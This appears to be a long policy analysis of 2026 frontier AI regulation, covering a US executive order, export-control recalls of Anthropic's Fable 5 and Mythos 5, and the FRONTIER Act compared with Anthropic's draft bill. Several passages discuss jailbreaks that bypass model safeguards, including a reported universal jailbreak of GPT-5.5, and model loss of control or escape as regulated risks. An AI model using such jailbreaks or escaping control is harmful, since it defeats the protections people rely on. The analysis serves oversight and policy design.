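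On balance, the drafters had the authority to write a list, and the four risks they made mandatory are sensible. Moving discrimination off the list was a political decision that independent experts should not have made. In a note in the December draft, the AI Office had already observed that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never signed the code, and that the list might therefore belong in the office's own guidelines. The chairs seem to have recognised the problem too, because when they finished they asked the Commission to state publicly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission did so, companies could challenge that reading in court and the Parliament could question the officials responsible, neither of which is easy with a voluntary code written by appointed experts.

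## US executive action in 2026 and the dispute over missing standards

California and the EU had published definitions, though disputed ones, but the US government began restricting individual models in June 2026 without publishing any. The Trump administration had opposed rules on frontier models and revoked Executive Order 14110. Yet between 2 and 26 June it ordered a testing programme, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. That month, OpenAI staff argued publicly about why officials had no standards ready to apply.

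### The June executive order

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The White House's cyber office then held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with industry trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A draft order in May would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release. Some in industry wanted 14 days, as the lobbying firm BGR recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump put off signing because he feared losing ground to China, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

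The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to any "covered frontier model". A model qualifies if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines that its hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. The order does not require developers to take part. A developer may offer the government access during the 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance.

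This is a capability threshold, and it covers only cyberattacks, the field where testers had made the most progress. It leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. A developer can calculate its own training compute, but it has to ask the government whether its model is "covered". Nobody could have answered that question on 2 June, because officials had 60 days to write the benchmark.

The order gave that job to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. But NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. BGR says officials added the Secretary after the May draft.

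### The restrictions on particular models

Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had given the warning. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos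 5.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and said no tester had yet found a universal one. This is the account of a company defending its product, but its objection to the standard is sound. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would remove every frontier model from sale.

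On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let more than 100 listed American institutions use Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but published no test for whether safeguards were appropriate. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*), and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

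| Measure | Danger it addressed | Where the definition came from |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Security agencies, which had 60 days to write it |
| Contracts directive, 5 June | None; it told agencies to drop AI suppliers that limit government use of their products | Possibly the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Export controls, 12 June | Reportedly a jailbreak and access by a group linked to China | Warnings from companies; no published definition |
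| Request to OpenAI, late June | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | No published definition |
| Partial release of Mythos 5, 26 June | Access without "appropriate safeguards" | The Commerce Secretary's own judgement |

Some policy experts link the contracts directive to the Pentagon dispute, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

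Just Security points out that the executive order invoked no statute that could support mandatory preclearance, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without one. Officials got a similar result with their existing power over exports. Congress designed export controls to restrict who receives a technology, so using them does not require anyone to define when a model is safe enough to sell.

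The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only participating companies may see it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The National Cyber Director also told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

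The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. That seems fair, because a developer that had seen Fable disappear would ask for permission even though section 3(c), read alone, indicates that it needs none.

### Achiam's charge and Ecoffet's question

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, blamed AI safety advocates. He argued that they had years and plenty of money to write standards a government could adopt, and failed to do so. His colleague Adrien Ecoffet called for an inquiry into why the people who most wanted regulation had so little influence on it when it came. Achiam has since left the company, according to TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

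During the exchange, Shakeel Hashim, editor of Transformer, linked to its 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Advocates had therefore offered at least one precise definition, and California, New York and the EU had put versions of it into law. But a compute threshold could not have settled the Fable case, because it identifies which models deserve scrutiny, and everybody already agreed that Fable did.

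Ecoffet's question also predates the 2026 crisis. On 30 June 2025, when Congress seemed about to impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, Hashim wrote that the safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". The deal behind the moratorium collapsed less than 24 hours later, as he admits in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The movement seems to have little influence in the White House and much more in the state capitals, so an inquiry limited to the White House would miss much of it.

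### The standards available in early 2026

Achiam's charge is easier to test against particular documents. NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had described how the forum's members test for dangerous abilities, and METR had compared twelve company policies. There were also statutes, a European code and a vetoed bill.

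| Text | What it supplied | What it told an official about release |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | A way for an organisation to manage its risks | Nothing, since it sets no tolerable level of risk |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Three methods of testing capability | Nothing; each company sets its own thresholds |
| METR's comparison | The wording of company thresholds | Nothing about which wording is adequate |
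| California's SB 53 | Subjects a company must disclose | A developer may release once it has published its report |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers, safety margins and outside testing | A company may not proceed if risks are unacceptable, but it chooses the tiers |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A duty of reasonable care | No release if an "unreasonable" risk remains |

Only the last two contain anything like a rule for refusing a release, and neither specifies a measurement officials could use to decide when to apply it.

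The Frontier Model Forum report comes closest to a testing manual. It describes three tests in sequence, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model with an earlier one they judged safe. If the new model is stronger, they use a bottleneck assessment to check whether it can do the step that usually defeats attackers, such as laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, they run a threat simulation, which compares how well people with and without the model carry out a harmless version of much of the attack.

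Anthropic in effect defended Fable by comparing it with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But nobody outside OpenAI had fully verified GPT-5.5's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in the model after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The comparison shows that recalling only Fable was inconsistent, but not that either model was safe.

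The report also explicitly excludes methods for judging safeguards, which officials needed on 12 June. They knew that Fable was capable and had to decide how serious a weakness in its safeguards was. Stelling and colleagues had found in 2025 that no company's own framework set a measurable standard for this either.

Such a standard could count the tasks that a jailbreak unlocks. Suppose evaluators keep a list of 200 hacking tasks that a model should refuse, and a rule suspends access to the model when a jailbreak unlocks more than 10 that no public model can do. If a jailbreak unlocked 4 tasks, all of which public models already do, the developer would fix it while the model stayed on sale. If a jailbreak unlocked 150, including 30 that no public model can do, the developer would have to withdraw the model. People would dispute the threshold of 10, and the rule would become looser as public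 models improved. But the developer would know the rule before release, and an official could apply it in an afternoon.

### Why officials improvised

Achiam was right that some of the necessary standards did not exist. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined what it would take to carry out a federal blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June. She found no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, or even dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. The blueprint would require evaluation before release but leave CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies. OpenAI has far more money than any advocacy group and unlimited access to its own models, yet it had not supplied the tests either, so the advocates' idleness can't be the main reason for the gap. Khan adds that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition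 of a reportable "critical" incident four years later, although a government agency was responsible for writing one.

The missing rule for jailbreaks supports Achiam's argument better. Drafting one would have needed expertise but not secret access to a model, and developers had said openly that jailbreaks were inevitable. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* had recommended work on crisis preparedness as something even a sceptical government might accept.

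Other standards existed, but officials could not easily use them. Khan observes that the company commitments, the state laws and the EU Code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. She considers disclosure rules the readiest for Congress to adopt, but a disclosure template would not help an official decide that night whether to recall a model. Officials also lacked people who could adapt the material. A former Biden adviser told Politico that because the administration had been dismissive of the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as PYMNTS reports. He worked for the rival party's president, but the timetable supports his account, since the administration ordered the benchmark only in June.

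Anthropic says, however, that it worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers in the weeks before Fable's launch, and that they and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 8, 2026* (2026), a brief newsletter item, reports that the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 in July after CAISI had tested it. If both accounts are right, officials had evidence about Fable before they acted and could obtain more within weeks.

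Politics probably explains why they did not wait for it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that a federal court had granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute. Dean Ball, who describes himself as predisposed to sympathise with the administration, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that David Sacks had earlier praised OpenAI for widely releasing GPT-5.5, which Sacks called about as capable as Mythos. Ball thinks politicians are good at judging whether a company has behaved fairly but badly placed to judge how severe a jailbreak is, especially when they have only a few days and already dislike the company.

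The administration restricted OpenAI's model two weeks after Anthropic's, so hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain its actions. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, but both had to limit their releases without seeing a standard. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to the new policy, so the administration's allies did not agree on a standard either.

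*Best practices already exist*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, blames a lack of political will. It argues that governments could adopt incident reporting and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) now, and would learn from them whether current methods are enough. The argument is persuasive for reporting but weaker for release decisions, because an official willing to act would still have had to invent the threshold.

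Officials had to improvise because the tests were missing, but politics better explains how they did it. They could have asked CAISI to publish a provisional scale and invited corrections, as the biologists at Asilomar did with their containment levels. They chose a classified benchmark and a private framework instead. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But those reasons do not justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result. The secrecy also makes Achiam's remedy harder to carry out, because an outside group that drafted a better standard could not compare it with the government's.

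## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed his executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially among lawmakers.

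The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both use the harm threshold from California's SB 53 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in who applies it. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model before any court reviews the case. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators certify themselves, and only a federal court can stop a model.

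### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their June draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft.

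The legal research institute LawAI argued for passing a statute soon. In its view, the government had scrambled to respond to a frontier model, using powers not designed for AI and giving the affected company no due process.

The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced systems (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

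### How the federal definition differs from California's

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. The harm must still arise from a single incident, which excludes a long campaign of small attacks. But SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while the federal bill adds cyber weapons and covers any assistance "that is not publicly available".

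Adding cyber weapons partly closes a gap in SB 53, which seems to exclude an attack on hospitals if a criminal directs the model step by step. The federal bill would cover that attack if the model helped write the malicious software. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so it might still exclude an attack that relied only on stolen passwords.

The phrase "not publicly available" avoids a dispute about what counts as expert help but could lead to one about what is already available. Both laws exclude information that people can already find elsewhere, and under both, another general-purpose AI model does not count as "elsewhere". The federal bill applies this rule about other models to information but not to assistance, so once one company sells a model that helps novices with a pathogen, a second company could argue that such help is now publicly available and that its own model therefore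 creates no catastrophic risk. A court might well reject that argument, but the drafters could rule it out by repeating the rule for assistance.

The bill's incident reporting rule is much broader than SB 53's. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The report would be due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe the incident had happened. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under this rule if at least one of the models involved was trained using more than 10^26 operations.

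Anthropic (2026) had published its own policy recommendations, the *Advanced AI Framework*, on 10 June. The framework would have covered more models than the bill because its threshold was 10^25 operations, but it made a loss of control reportable only if it caused death or injury. The intrusion could have gone unreported under either proposal, because the models were too small for the bill or the harm was not serious enough for Anthropic's framework.

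### Three tiers of developer

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a report whenever it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents.

Two higher tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, register with the Commerce Department, and regularly report the risks from models it uses internally. A "very large" frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed verifier.

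Three hypothetical companies show how the tests interact. The last row assumes that each company's revenue and spending are spread evenly over the three years.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Revenue over three years | $30 million | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $2 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
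| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | None |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | No | Yes | No |
| Licensed verifier | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covered by Anthropic's June framework | No | Yes | Yes |

Company C spends the most but has no duties, because each of its models falls below 10^26 operations. It could release a model as capable as Company B's without publishing anything about it. Such a company is realistic, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below this threshold. Company B also benefits, because its duties apply only to its models above the threshold.

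Company A is a well-funded laboratory with almost nothing on sale. It has spent twice the minimum for the middle tier, but its revenue is too low to qualify. If it keeps its model for internal use, it also never has to publish a release report, and the government would hear about the model only after an incident. The revenue test matters only for companies like this, because the spending test already exempts firms that spend little on AI. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework, so the revenue test isn't needed to protect start-ups.

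Anthropic's June framework avoided this problem by covering companies that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Company A's spending averages about $670 million a year, so the framework would not yet have covered it, but would have done so as soon as its spending passed $1 billion, whatever its sales.

### A threshold that can rise but not fall

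The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The rules would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for verifiers, and define when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties. SB 53 has no such minimum requirements, so companies can lower the standard they must meet by promising less.

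The 180-day deadline is optimistic. US agencies often take longer to make rules, and the European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI had almost two years and still missed their deadline.

The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Under the bill's sensible instructions for using this power, each threshold should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and the Under Secretary must take better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary couldn't do.

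Suppose that in 2028 the Under Secretary finds that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can guide a novice through making a pathogen. This finding would belong in the review that the bill requires at least every two years. But in that review the Under Secretary may decide only "whether an increase is warranted", and so could publish evidence that the threshold is too high yet be unable to lower it.

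In its comments on the draft California Report, LawAI recommended several ways to keep a definition current, including a statement of purpose, periodic reviews and a capable official to make the updates. The FRONTIER Act has all of these, but the official can correct only one kind of mistake.

There is a reasonable case for the restriction. An agency that can lower the threshold can bring new companies under its authority without a vote in Congress, and a start-up planning next year's training run would have to guess where the threshold will be. Congress could address these concerns by setting a floor of, for example, 10^25 operations, and by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold only for companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI. The tiers already protect small companies from the expensive duties, so lowering the threshold would cost them little.

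### When a risk counts as acceptable

Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. No company in SaferAI's 2025 study had explained how it chose an acceptable level of risk. A legal definition could therefore be an advance, but this one has serious problems.

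Suppose a model will produce $200 billion in benefits a year, and the worst danger is a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. If one verifier puts the yearly chance of the pandemic at 1 per cent, the expected harm is $100 billion a year and the model passes. If another verifier puts it at 3 per cent, the expected harm is $300 billion and the model fails. No existing biological test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance, so the outcome depends on which verifier the developer hires.

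The definition also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion a year could halve the 1 per cent risk, preventing an expected $50 billion of harm. The definition wouldn't require the safeguard, because the model's benefits already exceed its risk. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably have required it, because negligence law often compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

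This definition allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits rose to $600 billion a year, a 5 per cent yearly chance of the same pandemic would be acceptable. The people who benefit may not be the ones who die in the pandemic, and the bill doesn't explain how to weigh lives against profits or medical discoveries.

How large a chance of mass death the public should accept is a political question, but under this bill a private organisation would answer it while reviewing a client. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for those assessments and may consult expert panels. The sponsors could reply that nobody knows the right number and that a fixed limit would soon look arbitrary. That uncertainty is a good reason to delegate the methods of measurement, but not the decision about how much risk to accept. Congress could keep the general comparison and add a duty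 to adopt any safeguard that clearly costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

### What the licensed verifiers would do

To become an independent verifier, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding it independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. Once a developer hired it, the verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

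After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to say whether it considered the response adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

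The bill mostly penalizes procedural violations. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government, but there is no fine for falling short of the "acceptable" standard. A developer that received a bad assessment could publish it, explain its disagreement and carry on, unless the danger was imminent. The Under Secretary's rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory, so they might close part of this gap.

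Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing their licence discourages this, because the Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to fall below the standard, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for wilful misconduct. Perhaps few organisations would take the work without this immunity, but it makes the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences the main check on careless verification.

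### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has two stages:

- A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts for up to 45 days.
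- A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts for up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims.

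This procedure would have improved on the treatment of Fable 5 in June, because Commerce would have had to identify the danger, specify what would end the restriction and describe any remedy open to Anthropic. But Fable was off the market for only 19 days, so one provisional order could have covered the whole episode without Anthropic ever getting before a judge.

The bill also would not have specified how serious a jailbreak had to be. The Secretary does not have to publish methods for judging such risks, but if the Secretary has published them, a final order must rest on an assessment that applies them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, but can overrule that advice.

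The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk doesn't clearly require the disaster to be near. The term means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today meets the definition even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably read "imminent" as adding some further requirement, but the drafters could have written that the harm, as well as the risk, must be near.

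Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. A developer could sue over an export control or an informal demand that served the same purpose. Officials might avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as a foreign group's access to the model. The limit also applies only to models above the compute threshold. If Company C's model became dangerous, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, and officials would have to improvise, as they did in June.

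### Anthropic's draft and the courts

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the usual threshold. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

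*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

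Calvin is right that the draft lists only reasons to refuse an order, but a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would probably still consider that risk when weighing the order's downsides. The rejection of deference matters more, because a judge with no technical staff would have to resolve disputes between Anthropic's engineers and the government's about, for example, whether a jailbreak exposed a new ability. The side with the burden of proof is likely to lose such a dispute when the evidence is unclear, as evidence about biological danger usually has been.

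Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved. The Commerce Department had shut off two of the company's models in June without explaining the danger, and the FRONTIER Act would give the first decision to the Secretary of Commerce. One of the options in Anthropic's June framework was a better compromise. An agency would have to go to court for its remedies, but in an imminent danger it could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The Secretary could then keep a dangerous model off the market while a judge studied the case, but could not keep a safe one off for long.

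### Evaluators who certify themselves

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluation, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could still replace a strict evaluator the following year.

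The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same weakness. Large developers pay for their own yearly audits, and the auditors don't need a licence either. But these audits check only whether a developer followed its own framework. The bill requires a licensed verifier for the harder question of whether the framework is good enough.

Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for the evaluators or define what makes a model safe. The draft would also displace state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law displacing state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

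Hashim also considered the draft's provisions on company security, and on what to do when a model escapes containment or AI automates AI research, to be improvements on the FRONTIER Act. The last is a significant omission from the FRONTIER Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk does not mention automated research.

Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. His response addressed the criticism about state laws more directly than the criticisms about evaluators and courts.

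### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes a rule, or the body that enforces it, to serve its own interests. Hashim wrote that in the draft, Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. Four months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted the opposite complaint about Anthropic's framework, that the company was proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. People can suspect a company's motives whether it proposes a strict law or a weak one, so the strictness of a proposal is poor evidence of capture.

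In June, Anthropic wanted the government to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign some of them at random. Anthropic's October draft bill contained no standards or licensing for evaluators, which makes such shopping easier. Critics' objections on this point matched Anthropic's own advice from June.

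Fear of enforcement, rather than greed, could explain the change. Anthropic published the framework two days before the government restricted its models. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company had become "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. That fear is understandable, but a company that has just fought with a regulator is badly placed to decide how much power the regulator should have.

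Capture can also happen after a law passes. In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for a danger decides what counts as dangerous. A neutral statute that relies on benchmarks written by industry is therefore, in her view, in effect an industry regime. She accepts that regulators need the companies' expertise, but proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to a public body.

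By that standard, the FRONTIER Act offers some protection, because the Under Secretary must approve a verifier's methods. But the verifiers would propose those methods, and most of the available experience is at the companies they would assess. Developers' frameworks must also draw on widely accepted industry practice, which the same few companies have largely created.

### Displacing state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025, but Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that such a standard would require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of government involved. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, but it covers only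 three subjects related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits or verifies them, and which incidents they report.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The text is less clear, because it prevents states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. Assuming that the sponsors' reading is right, the timetable would be:

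| Time after enactment | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | States stop enforcing their frontier safety laws; developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| 180 days | Deadline for the new rules and for a channel to report incidents |
| One year | Large developers must publish frameworks and hire auditors |
| One year after Commerce licenses the first available verifier | Very large developers must retain a verifier |

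For up to a year, then, no law in force would require an American developer to publish a safety framework, although SB 53 does now. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then immediately licensed a verifier, very large developers would have until about eighteen months after enactment to hire one. Khan had warned of such a gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which also specified preemption in more detail than the system that would replace state law. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state law lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

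The bill's preemption would also make its compute threshold harder to correct. California's AB 1 would lower the state threshold to 10^25 operations, but it covers disclosure, evaluation and incidents, and the federal bill would preempt state law on those subjects. States therefore could not lower the threshold for those duties, and neither could the Under Secretary. California's SB 27 might survive because it covers a different subject, limiting how much computing power goes to frontier research.

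State attorneys general would keep a useful role under the FRONTIER Act, since they could opt in to receive incident reports and assessments and could sue developers for penalties. Anthropic's draft would displace much the same state laws but, according to Hashim, would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. So it would block the emergency shutdown power that California's officials recommended in November, which the FRONTIER Act's wording seems not to block. In June, Anthropic had wanted Congress to preempt state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the company's own framework.

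### How much to settle in the statute

OpenAI's blueprint also tries to decide what Congress should write into law now and what it should leave for later. The company wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the state laws, which Lehane (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The blueprint would also require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release.

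| Text | What an agency would settle later | Who would judge a developer's safety measures | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Evaluation methods, developed with the companies | CAISI and assessors it certifies | CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Standards for evaluators, and possibly licences | Independent evaluators | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen |
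| FRONTIER Act, July | Minimum requirements, licences and higher thresholds | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders |
| Anthropic's draft, October | No standards for evaluators or for safe models | Self-certified evaluators | A federal court, if Commerce petitions |

Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", the term on which its evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend. If CAISI missed its deadline because it was short of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The safeguard would be weakest when many powerful models arrived at once. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. She also doubts that the country needs a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and government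 staff could assess them directly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would give agencies more power than OpenAI would, by letting them set formal standards. Dean Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, took nearly the opposite approach. It combined transparency for frontier models with greater reliance on the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, and proposed a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. The Great American AI Act's preemption was also to last three years, though that alone doesn't show that its sponsors borrowed the idea.

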